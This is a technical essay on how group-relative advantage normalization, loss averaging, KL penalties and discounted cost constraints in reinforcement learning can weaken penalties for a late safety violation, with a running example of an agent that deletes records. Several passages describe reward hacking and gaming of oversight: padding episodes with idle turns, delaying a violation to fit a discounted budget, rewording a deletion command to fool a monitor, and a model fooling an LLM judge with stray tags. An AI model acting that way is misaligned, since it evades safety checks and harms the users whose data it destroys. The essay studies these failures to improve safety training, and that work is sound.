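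Subtracting the mean removes a penalty that every episode in the group receives, while dividing by the standard deviation strengthens a penalty that few receive. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives the strengthening factor as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The factor is 2 when half the episodes succeed and about 10 when 99% do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same effect as a change of objective, in which GRPO with very large groups in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. A group of eight cannot produce a factor of 10, because its smallest nonzero violation rate is one in eight, which gives a factor of about 3.

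Researchers usually treat this factor as a flaw. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls it a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, objects that the formula emphasizes prompts whose responses nearly all get the same reward over prompts with more mixed results. For a rare safety violation, though, extra weight on a 7–1 split helps. Liu, Liu and colleagues also see a benefit for sparse rewards, where emphasizing the differences within a group keeps the training signal reliable.

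The drawback is that trivial differences get the same treatment. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web research agents with up to 75 tool turns and used a language model to score the answers. Because its scores vary slightly from one judgment to the next, they subtract the average of the other episodes in the group without dividing the result, so a gap of 0.02 between two episodes stays 0.02. If one episode in a group of eight successful episodes includes a deletion, it gets an advantage of −1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this baseline is the same as Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor, which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

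In at least one small comparison, the choice hardly affected accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Dr. GRPO's average was about one point higher, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs.

### Normalizing each step's reward

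*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also tried a version with process rewards, which score each step of a solution separately. This version pools the rewards from all steps of all responses in a group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its step and all later steps.

Because most turns contain no violation, normalization makes a penalty very large. Suppose the only process reward is −1 for a deletion and one of the eight agents deletes the records. Normalization turns that one nonzero value among 800 into −28.3. If all eight agents delete the records, each penalty still becomes −9.9, because the other 792 values are zero. The table compares the resulting advantages when each method receives only the deletion penalties, with γ = 1.

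| Method | Turn 90, one agent deletes | Turn 20, one deletes | Turn 90, all eight delete | Turn 20, all delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the other episodes' mean | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | −2.65 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Return batch normalization | −2.79 | −2.79 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Per-step normalization | −27.9 | −25.5 | −9.0 | −2.0 |

Per-step normalization can also affect episode length. When the average process reward is negative, subtracting it gives each harmless turn a small positive reward, 0.035 if one agent deletes and 0.10 if all do. These rewards add up over later turns, so the advantage is weaker at turn 20 than at turn 90. An agent could also increase its total reward by adding idle turns. If the average is positive, extra turns lower the total instead.

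*DeepSeekMath* reported better accuracy with process rewards than with a single reward per response on two mathematics benchmarks. *SocialRL* (2026) uses much the same normalization for conversations but discounts the later turns. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also normalizes process rewards over all steps, but it adds each reward only to its own step, along with GRPO's advantage for the whole episode. If the deletion received a process penalty, turn 20 would then be penalized only through the advantage that GRPO gives every turn.

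### Combining reward and cost: Constrained GRPO

So far, episodes have differed only in the penalty. Usually task success varies too, and then the order of operations matters. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) study this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* for agents with a cost budget, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

The obvious method is to combine the task reward R and the cost C first, as S = λ_R R − λC, and then normalize S as GRPO does. If Z_R and Z_C are the reward and the cost after separate normalization, the advantage works out to

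A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_total) Z_R − (λ σ_C/σ_total) Z_C

where σ_R, σ_C and σ_total are the standard deviations of R, C and S within the group. The effective weight on cost is thus λ·σ_C/σ_total and not λ. Constrained GRPO normalizes the reward and the cost separately and combines them afterward, as λ_R Z_R − λZ_C, so the weights stay as set.

For example, suppose that four of eight agents complete the task and one of those four also deletes the records. Then σ_R is 0.5 and σ_C is 0.33. With the reward weight fixed at 1, the effective weights are:

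| λ | Combined first: cost | Combined first: reward | Normalized first: cost | Normalized first: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |

When the code combines reward and cost before normalizing, a fivefold increase in λ raises the weight on cost by little more than half and mostly shrinks the weight on reward. The ratio of cost weight to reward weight rises fivefold within this group, but it starts from 0.66 because the cost varies less than the reward.

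The larger distortion occurs in groups where only one of the two signals varies. If every agent succeeds and one violates, σ_total equals λσ_C and the effective weight on cost is 1, even when λ = 0.01. If no agent violates, the effective weight on reward is 1, however far training has lowered λ_R. Combining the signals before normalizing can therefore enforce a constraint too strictly or too weakly, and Girgis and colleagues found one example of each.

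In the first experiment, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to a goal. Lava covered 20% of the tiles, and the agent also had to keep its battery above 10%. The budget for each constraint was a 1% violation rate. Over five runs of 512,000 episodes, combining first pushed both violation rates close to zero early and kept them there, although the multipliers were small. In runs with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 made the agent avoid nearly all lava. Normalizing first let violations rise toward the budget and made training more stable. In the fixed-weight runs, it also led more agents to the goal. A developer who wants no violations might prefer the stricter result from combining first, but that result came from the normalization, not the budget.

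The second experiment trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving in NAVSIM-v2, a simulated benchmark. The constraints required 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay in the drivable area and 99% to follow the correct driving direction. The table gives results for real scenes, then for synthetic scenes that test recovery from errors.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stayed in drivable area | Route progress | Overall score |
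|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined first | 95.5% / 81.0% | 88.7% / 78.4% | 0.868 / 0.939 | 0.743 / 0.436 |
| Normalized first | 95.7% / 85.3% | 92.8% / 83.0% | 0.796 / 0.863 | 0.774 / 0.516 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 98.6% / 89.5% | 89.1% / 81.2% | 0.721 / 0.767 | 0.737 / 0.536 |

Here, combining before normalizing enforced the constraints too weakly. The multiplier for the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below target while route progress kept increasing. This follows from the formula if many groups contain no difference in compliance, since progress then counts in full. Normalizing first did better on both constraints but still missed the 99% target on the test scenes. PPO avoided more collisions than either version of GRPO.

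The multipliers mattered more than the order of normalization in this experiment. With fixed weights, GRPO's overall score on real scenes was between 0.445 and 0.623, below the model's score of 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

The third experiment used school mathematics problems and did not measure safety. The main reward was for short answers, while correctness, format and whole-number answers were constraints. Normalizing first raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 80.2% at 3 billion, and from 73.1% to 88.7% at 7 billion. PPO with a multiplier scored slightly higher at 7 billion (89.1%) but much lower at the smaller sizes.

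Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing first doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. For example, a lone violation in a group of eight counts 2.65 times λ, while each of four violations in a group of the same size counts only λ. Their weights also sum to 1, so raising one multiplier still lowers the others. The constraints applied to whole episodes, so it's unclear how the method would divide blame between a late violation and an earlier decision.

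### GDPO and MO-GRPO

Two related methods normalize each reward separately but keep the weights fixed. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ordinary GRPO with very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the combined advantage is σᵢ/σ_total, its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. High-variance rewards therefore dominate. If half of all episodes succeed and 1% violate a safety constraint, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, and the safety reward's correlation with the advantage is only 0.2. After separate normalization, each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards.

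The test task was English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the paper's example, the GRPO-trained model returned simple English instead of Japanese. MO-GRPO scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A judge model preferred MO-GRPO's output to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

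In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem. GRPO gives the same advantages to quite different outcomes. With two episodes and two rewards of 0 or 1, total scores of (0, 1) and (0, 2) both become (−0.71, +0.71). GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the second pair becomes (−1.41, +1.41). It then normalizes the sum over the whole batch to keep updates from growing with the number of rewards.

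On a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness and format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO gave 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format. Training can therefore fail completely on one reward without the division, though removing it had little effect in the single-reward comparison above.

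Normalizing rewards separately doesn't guarantee that their weights determine which one the model prioritizes. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for safety is to withhold the completion reward after a deletion, as described earlier. None of these GDPO or MO-GRPO experiments measured safety violations.

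### Averaging the loss over tokens

After computing the advantages, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each episode and then over episodes, so a token in an episode ten times as long has a tenth of the weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a length bias. Among good responses, the update favors short ones, and among bad responses, it penalizes long ones less per token. Five popular PPO codebases it examined had the same bias, although PPO's published objective does not.

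Dr. GRPO replaces the episode's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. Another option, which *DAPO* uses, is to average over all tokens in the batch. Suppose the deleting agent writes 20,000 tokens, including 200 in the deletion turn, and seven other agents write 2,000 each:

| Method | Weight of a token in the long episode | Weight of a token in a short episode | Deletion turn's share of the total weight |
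|---|---|---|---|
| Average per episode | 1/160,000 | 1/16,000 | 0.13% |
| Average over all tokens | 1/34,000 | 1/34,000 | 0.59% |
| Divide by a constant (20,000 per episode) | 1/160,000 | 1/160,000 | 0.59% |

With per-episode averaging, an agent that writes another 20,000 tokens after the deletion halves the weight on the deletion turn. Dividing by a constant instead leaves that weight unchanged. Averaging over all tokens in the batch lowers every token's weight equally, so the deletion turn keeps its weight relative to the other agents' turns.

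Tai and colleagues chose per-episode averaging for their 75-turn agents to keep long episodes from dominating the update. In the example, the deleting episode would have 59% of the total weight if the loss averaged over all tokens, and GRPO would spread nearly all of that blame over harmless turns. But in Tai and colleagues' runs, episodes with wrong answers used more tool calls than those with right answers throughout training, so per-episode averaging probably gave failures less blame per token.

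In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO limited the growth in response length during training and made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. The experiment changed both the length averaging and the division by the standard deviation.

### Negative rewards and longer responses

Fatemi and colleagues derive a similar bias for PPO. Suppose that γ is 1, the only reward r arrives at the last of T tokens, and the critic's estimate just before it is V. The last error is then R = r − V. Under GAE, a token j steps earlier receives λʲR from this error, so the total over all tokens is R(1 − λᵀ)/(1 − λ), or about 20R for a long response at λ = 0.95. Averaging over tokens divides this by T, and the loss is approximately

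L ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

For a fixed negative R, the loss is positive and shrinks as the response gets longer. With R = −1, the loss is 0.01 for 2,000 tokens and 0.001 for 20,000. The critic's errors at other tokens add a bounded term. At λ = 1, the loss is −R at any length, but the effect of the critic's errors can grow in proportion to T.

The same calculation applies to the deletion penalty at turn 90. GAE passes the penalty to roughly the last 20 tokens before it, and per-episode averaging then divides by the total number of tokens in the episode, including those the agent writes after the penalty. Dividing by a constant instead would remove this dependence on length.

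Fatemi and colleagues tested the link with length by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four mathematics problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer. This fits their account, although a plot of loss against length cannot by itself show which caused the other.

But they disagree with the Dr. GRPO analysis. They point out that the sum over tokens grows with the length it is divided by, so when every token has the same advantage, the average for the episode stays about the same. They instead explain that in GRPO, a negative advantage makes every sampled token less likely, including the one that ends the response, so the model tends to continue.

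Both arguments can be right, because they concern different quantities. The total for an episode may not depend on its length, but the weight on each token does. For a late violation, the weight on the tokens that caused it matters more. If a negative advantage also discourages stopping, dividing by a constant instead of the length would not remove all the pressure toward longer episodes.

### Reward floors

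Some reward formulas also set a minimum. Tai and colleagues compute each episode's reward as

r = max{0, a + b − p}

where a is the answer's score from 0 to 1, b is a bonus of up to 0.1, and p is the sum of penalties of 0.1 each for faults such as repeated searches. An episode that makes more than one tool call in any round gets 0 regardless of its score. Without the floor, an agent with a negative reward could raise it to 0 by breaking that rule.

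These penalties concern efficiency, but in the running example the same floor would limit a safety penalty in two ways. An agent that completes the task and deletes the records would get 0 whether the penalty was 1 or 100. An agent that fails the task would get 0 whether or not it deleted the records, so the penalty would give it no reason to leave them alone. Subtracting the safety penalty after applying the floor would avoid both problems, as long as breaking the tool-call rule does not cancel the penalty.

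## KL penalties that add up over long episodes

Even a late penalty that reaches the right turn at full strength competes with the other terms in the reward. In much language-model training, one of those terms is the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For the token at step t, the penalty is

β [log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) − log πref(aₜ | sₜ)]

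The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The difference in brackets is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. It can be negative for a single token, but its average over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the score for a response usually arrives once, at the end, while the KL penalty applies at every token. With γ = 1, as Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out, the expected per-token divergences add up to the divergence between the two models' complete outputs. Suppose the 20,000 tokens in the running example diverge by 0.002 nats on average (some, perhaps the early ones, by much more) and β is 0.05. The KL penalty for the episode is then

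20,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 2.0

This is twice the penalty for the deletion. In an episode of 200,000 tokens it would be 20.

However, the agent incurs this charge whether or not it deletes the records. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives the gradient for a reward with a KL penalty and shows that it multiplies the whole episode's update by R − βK, where R is the episode's reward and K is its summed log-ratio. If K = 40 and βK = 2, a clean success totals 1 − 2 = −1 and a success with a deletion totals 0 − 2 = −2. Subtracting a group average removes the shared −2 and leaves a difference of 1, the full penalty for deletion. The KL penalty reduces this difference only to the extent that a safe episode accumulates more KL than an unsafe one.

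### What it costs to change one decision

For a reward R(y) on a complete episode y, the policy that best trades reward against KL is

π*(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe episode multiplies the weight of those episodes by exp(−C/β). The log-odds of an unsafe episode therefore fall by exactly C/β, regardless of the number of tokens. In the running example, C/β is 20, which divides the odds of a deletion by about 485 million.

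*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the optimum for rewards of 0 or 1, and the same formulas give the penalty needed for a chosen violation rate. If the reference model deletes the records in 20% of episodes, reducing that to 0.1% requires shifting the log-odds by 5.5. At β = 0.05, a penalty of 0.28 would be enough.

Dymetman also gives the KL divergence for full compliance. Suppose the reference policy commits an act with probability p during an episode. A policy that never commits the act, and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities, diverges from the reference by −ln(1 − p). For p = 0.3 this is 0.36 nats, or a reward penalty of 0.018 at β = 0.05, regardless of episode length.

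The other tokens need not add to the divergence. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the divergence into two parts, the choice of action and the wording that expresses it. When the reward does not depend on the wording, the best policy keeps the reference policy's wording and diverges only in the choice of action. The 40 nats in the running example therefore come from other changes, such as changes in writing style, and not from avoiding the deletion.

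The optimum does much less about the enabling decision. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers problems in which the environment responds between actions. There, the value of a state is β log E[exp(Q/β)], with the average taken over the reference's actions. Take the first section's invented probabilities as the reference's behavior. With returns of 1 for leaving the records alone and 0 for deleting them, broad access is worth

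0.05 × log(0.5e²⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 0.965

Narrow access is worth 1, only 0.035 more than broad access, so the optimal policy still takes broad access in 25% of episodes, down from 40%. Dymetman's limit for small β also gives 25%. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to episodes without a violation, and a quarter of those episodes include broad access. A separate penalty of about 0.175 on broad access itself would reduce its share to 1%.

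Training may also miss the optimum. In a toy experiment with 27 possible sequences, nine of them valid, Dymetman trained a policy too simple to represent the ideal distribution. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the share of bad responses as settling where the push from the reward equals β times the shift in log-odds. In the model, that push weakens as bad responses become rare, so training could settle at a higher violation rate than the formula for the optimum predicts.

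### Longer safe routes

The total KL penalty does matter if the safe way to do the task takes more tokens and the policy's wording has drifted on those tokens. Changes in style are hard to confine to particular tokens because the same parameters produce all of them. Suppose the drift is fixed at 0.002 nats per token and the safe route is 5,000 tokens, or 25 turns, longer. The extra KL penalty of 0.5 then cancels half the penalty for the deletion.

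| Extra tokens on the safe route | Extra KL penalty | Net reward for choosing it | Fall in the log-odds of the unsafe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 200 (one turn) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 19.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 2 | −1 | −20 |

Even at 5,000 extra tokens, the optimal policy would cut the odds of the unsafe route by a factor of about 22,000. Past 10,000, it would take the unsafe route more often than the reference policy does.

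The table assumes that the unsafe route always leads to the deletion. When harm is only a possibility, a much smaller KL penalty can be enough to favor the unsafe route. Asking for confirmation takes one turn and adds 0.02 to the KL penalty, so if the deletion penalty is 1, asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of deletion by more than 2 percentage points, even without discounting.

A KL penalty of 0.02 per turn also equals the turn penalty in the earlier example of an agent that cannot complete its task. If a violation ends the episode, that agent can again gain 0.58 by committing a violation at turn 20, even though the developers set no turn penalty.

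### Harms that take many changes to avoid

At β = 0.05, a penalty of 1 can offset at most 20 nats of divergence. One decision rarely needs that much. But suppose avoiding the harm takes three separate decisions, each of which the reference makes safely only once in 1,000 tries. Making all three safely requires 3 × 6.9 = 20.7 nats, so the optimal policy would still cause the harm in about two thirds of episodes. A thousand small changes can add up to as much. If the reference chooses the safe token 98% of the time at each of 1,000 positions, making all of them safe takes 20.2 nats.

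Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. If a strategy has to change a constant fraction of the tokens by at least some minimum amount, its KL penalty grows at least in proportion to length. Removing a single harmful command therefore incurs a small KL penalty, but removing a harmful tone that runs through a long report may incur a large one.

They also argue that a summed KL penalty favors changing a short final answer over changing the reasoning before it. In their study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from a majority vote over its own answers eventually answered "1" to almost every mathematics problem, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. This collapse fits the argument, although the rest of their proof explains it without KL. The argument suggests that a KL penalty would do little to prevent an agent from making a small change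 that fools a monitor, such as rewording a deletion command.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, similarly separate long stretches of generated text from brief decisions, such as whether to accept an answer or try again. The KL penalty on the text grows with its length, while the penalty on a decision stays roughly constant, so they conclude that KL restrains the text far more than the decisions. This assumes a similar divergence at every token. In the running example, though, eliminating a deletion that the reference policy makes half the time adds 0.69 nats at one point, as much as about 350 ordinary tokens. Their experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on multiplication problems, so it does not isolate the effect of KL.

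### Weak credit and noisy returns

The C/β result assumes that the whole safety penalty is credited to the decision. The KL penalty on a decision applies immediately, but discounting or GAE may weaken a safety penalty that arrives 70 turns later.

Suppose an agent with broad access deletes the records half the time. With full credit, taking that access lowers the expected return by 0.5, which lowers its log-odds by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so the agent almost never takes it. With λ = 0.95 per turn and a critic whose value estimates don't change when the agent takes the access, only 2.8% of the penalty reaches turn 20. The log-odds then fall by only 0.28, and the rate of broad access settles at about 34%, down from 40%. Without a KL penalty, even this weak signal would keep lowering the rate for as long as deletions continued.

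The sum also adds noise. For two similar distributions, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice its mean. If the tokens vary independently, the total over 20,000 of them has a standard deviation of about 9 nats, or 0.45 in reward. When one of eight successful agents deletes the records, this noise typically weakens GRPO's advantage for that episode from −2.65 to about −1.6. When no agent deletes anything, the rewards differ only by this noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to a standard deviation of 1.

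### KL in the reward, in the loss, or absent

Developers can avoid the sum by moving the KL penalty from the reward to a token-level loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the gradient of the whole-sequence KL penalizes each token for its own divergence and that of all later tokens, while a token-level KL penalizes it only for its own. With the KL in the reward and γ = 1, the first token of turn 20 receives the penalty for 16,000 tokens, which is 1.6 in the running example. A token-level loss has no such term, so it adds no penalty to the choice of a safe route because that route is longer.

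Because of that omission, the loss version gives an incorrect gradient of the whole-sequence KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that several open-source projects differentiate a KL estimate as an ordinary loss, which generally does not produce the intended gradient.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the alternatives by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They used two estimates of the per-token KL, K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r, where r = πref/πθ.

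| Estimate and placement | Correct gradient for the whole-sequence KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No (averages to zero) | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (as in GRPO) | No | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward, which accumulates KL over the episode, had the better task performance. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. But responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and over that length the drift in the running example would incur a penalty of only 0.1.

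Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, with data from older policies. Both stable versions of the KL penalty prevented instability that appeared without one. These runs used a β of 0.005 and, on a number puzzle, responses of up to 4,096 tokens.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Their experiments suggest that the right choice depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. When a rule checked the answers to school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% accuracy without the KL penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy was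 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it, because the model trained without it learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and tags. Removing the KL penalty to protect a late safety penalty could therefore backfire if the safety penalty comes from a monitor that the agent can fool.

Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, which penalizes large gradients, reached 67.8% with the same judge and no KL penalty. Because it does not depend on distance from a reference model, it would not accumulate over an episode in the same way.

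None of these studies compared a fixed safety penalty with a KL penalty that accumulates as episodes get longer. They measured accuracy, reward or preference scores, mostly on single responses. A direct test would keep the safety penalty at 1, gradually lengthen the safe route, and count violations with the KL penalty in the reward, with it in the loss, and without it. If the test used a separate cost signal, it would also have to specify how training divides the KL penalty between reward and cost.

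### Dividing by length or refreshing the reference

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from documents in another language, averages the KL over tokens instead of summing it. It notes that a summed penalty has an effective strength of β times the length and can favor shorter outputs. With an average, the safe route in the earlier example could be 5,000 tokens longer without a larger penalty, as long as its average KL per token were the same.

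Penalizing the average instead gives an agent an incentive to write more tokens that match the reference, since these lower the average. To keep the original KL penalty of 2.0 for a 20,000-token episode, the coefficient on the average must be 1,000. Adding another 20,000 tokens with no divergence would then halve the KL penalty, a gain of 1, which is as large as the penalty for the deletion. Dividing by a fixed length would avoid this, but it is the same as using a smaller β on the sum, so a longer safe route would again incur a larger KL penalty.

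Words split into more tokens do not always receive a higher total KL penalty, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims they do and gives this as another reason to normalize. If the first token of a word nearly determines the rest, as the guide itself says is common, the later tokens add almost nothing to the divergence.

Developers can also periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which resets the accumulated drift to zero. Ackermann and colleagues say the original purpose of doing this was to keep the KL term from dominating the reward. They show that, at the optimum, i rounds of training that each start with a new reference are equivalent to one round with β/i. Four rounds at β = 0.05 would therefore lower the log-odds of a deletion by 80, compared with 20 for one round.

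On a summarization task, updating the reference model raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. The improvement was smaller or absent for some other models, and on an instruction-following task a fixed reference model worked better for the two larger models. Lowering β did not improve summarization as much, so a smaller KL penalty does not fully explain the gain.

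Refreshing the reference model can entrench unsafe behavior, which these win rates do not measure. If the agent has picked up a habit of taking broad access, the new reference model has the habit too, and the KL penalty then discourages the agent from losing it.

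## Kinds of safety constraint: expected total, per-state and almost-sure

A constraint limits the safety cost directly instead of weighing it against other terms in the reward. The quantity it limits determines whether a late violation counts as much as an early one. The most common kind of constraint discounts costs as a return discounts rewards, so late violations count less.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent has to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the cost cₜ within a limit d. In the running example, cₜ is 1 when the agent deletes the records and 0 on every other turn.

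*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the limit. The table merges those that differ only in detail and adds the undiscounted total and the average cost per turn. Its last column compares a violation at turn 90 with one at turn 0, for γ = 0.99.

| Limit on | Formula | Weight of turn 90 relative to turn 0 |
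|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected total | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | 0.405 |
| Undiscounted expected total | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | 1 |
| Average cost per turn | E[Σ cₜ] / T ≤ d, for T turns | 1 |
| Probability of any violation | P(cₜ > 0 at some t) ≤ d | 1 |
| Expected cost at every turn | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for all t | 1 if all dₜ are equal |
| Total cost, almost surely | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | 0.405, or 1 if γ = 1 |
| Cost at every turn, almost surely | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for all t | 1 if all dₜ are equal |

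"Almost surely" means with probability 1, so these limits apply to every episode and not to an average over episodes.

Developers often care most about the probability of any violation, but it is hard to constrain directly. Wachi and colleagues point to a simple substitute, the expected number of violations, which is never smaller than that probability. An undiscounted limit of 0.1 on the expected number therefore guarantees that at most 10% of episodes contain a violation, but this guarantee no longer holds with discounting. The limit can also be too strict, because an agent that deletes ten sets of records in 1% of its episodes reaches it even though the other 99% contain no violations.

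### What a discounted limit permits

Suppose the developers set a limit of 0.1 and use γ = 0.99. A deletion at turn 90 adds 0.405 to the discounted cost, so the agent can delete the records in about 25% of its episodes (0.1/0.405) and still meet the limit. At turn 0, it could delete them in only 10%.

At γ = 0.95, a deletion at turn 90 adds 0.0099, so an agent that deletes the records in every episode uses a tenth of its budget. An agent can commit one violation per episode and stay within budget if the violation comes at turn 45 or later. At γ = 0.99, the same is true from turn 230 onward.

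Developers who want at most 0.1 violations per episode, but whose training code discounts costs, can convert the limit. If violations are equally likely at every turn, the average weight of a violation over T turns is

(1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

For 100 turns at γ = 0.99, the average discount factor is 0.634, so the converted limit is 0.063. This limit is correct if the harm is spread evenly across turns. But if all the harm comes at turn 90, where the discount factor is 0.405, the agent can still delete the records in 16% of its episodes (0.063/0.405).

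The error grows with episode length. For 1,000 turns, the conversion gives a limit of 0.01, while a deletion at turn 900 adds about 0.0001 to the cost, so the agent could delete the records in every episode and stay within the limit. Converting with the weight at turn 90 would give the right limit for the running example, 0.040, but the developers would have to know in advance when violations happen. The agent could also get around any such conversion by waiting longer before it deletes anything.

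### Undiscounted costs and their price

Setting γ to 1 for the cost removes the problem, even if the reward keeps its own discount. The objections to doing so concern how well a critic can learn the expected future cost.

One objection is the extra noise described earlier, which Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, list among the drawbacks of a discount factor close to 1, along with slower convergence. With a single possible violation, though, discounting shrinks the estimate and its noise by the same factor. An estimate of a 10% deletion rate from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about one percentage point, or a tenth of the rate. Multiplying both the rate and its standard error by 0.405 leaves the relative error unchanged.

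The other objection is mathematical. A critic learns by repeatedly replacing its estimate for a state with the current cost plus γ times its estimate for the next state. If two critics start with different estimates and γ is less than 1, each round of replacements multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. This property, called a contraction, guarantees that both critics converge to the same answer. With γ = 1, the gap may never shrink. If the agent could run forever, the equation that the estimates must satisfy would not have a unique solution, because adding 5 to every estimate would still satisfy it.

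An agent with a turn limit does not have this problem. At the last turn, the future cost does not depend on any other estimate, and the correct values spread backward from there. In an episode of 100 turns, 100 rounds of exact updates are enough to correct every value. So for most language-model agents, the lack of a contraction is not a good reason to discount costs, although a neural critic may still learn slowly or badly.

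### Average cost per turn

For a task with no natural end, such as monitoring a server, the undiscounted total cost can grow without limit. The average cost per turn stays finite and weights every turn equally. Instead of estimating a discounted value, the critic subtracts the long-run average from the cost at every turn and estimates how much future costs exceed or fall short of that average.

Zhang and Ross adapt constrained policy optimization, an existing method for discounted limits, to average costs. The older method's bound on how far one update can exceed the limit becomes infinite as γ approaches 1. Their bound stays finite, but it grows with the time the agent takes to move between its usual states. In tests on three simulated robots whose average speed had to stay below 2.0, the robots earned high returns while respecting the limit. Because a speed limit applies at every step,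 this result provides little evidence about a single late violation. The experiment also did not compare average with discounted limits.

Their experiments without constraints are closer to the problem of late harm. A simulated humanoid had to run without falling, with a penalty of 100 for each fall in training. In tests of up to 10,000 steps, agents trained with the best discount factor, 0.95, fell after a median of about 450 steps. All ten agents trained on the average reward finished without falling. At γ = 0.95, a fall 100 steps ahead keeps only 0.6% of its penalty, which fits the result. But raising γ did not solve the problem, since 0.95 was the best value they found for this robot. They mainly measured task return and did not treat falls as a safety cost.

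A limit set at an average of 0.001 deletions per turn allows 0.1 deletions in a 100-turn episode but 0.2 in a 200-turn episode, so an agent could increase its allowance by adding idle turns. If a deployment never ends, a single deletion has no effect on the long-run average, however much damage it does. For the deletion to affect the average, the developers would have to apply a penalty on every turn while the records are missing.

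### Limits for each task and each turn

An expected-total constraint averages over tasks as well as over time. If 10% of tasks involve a database, an agent that deletes records in all of those tasks and does no harm elsewhere still meets a limit of 0.1.

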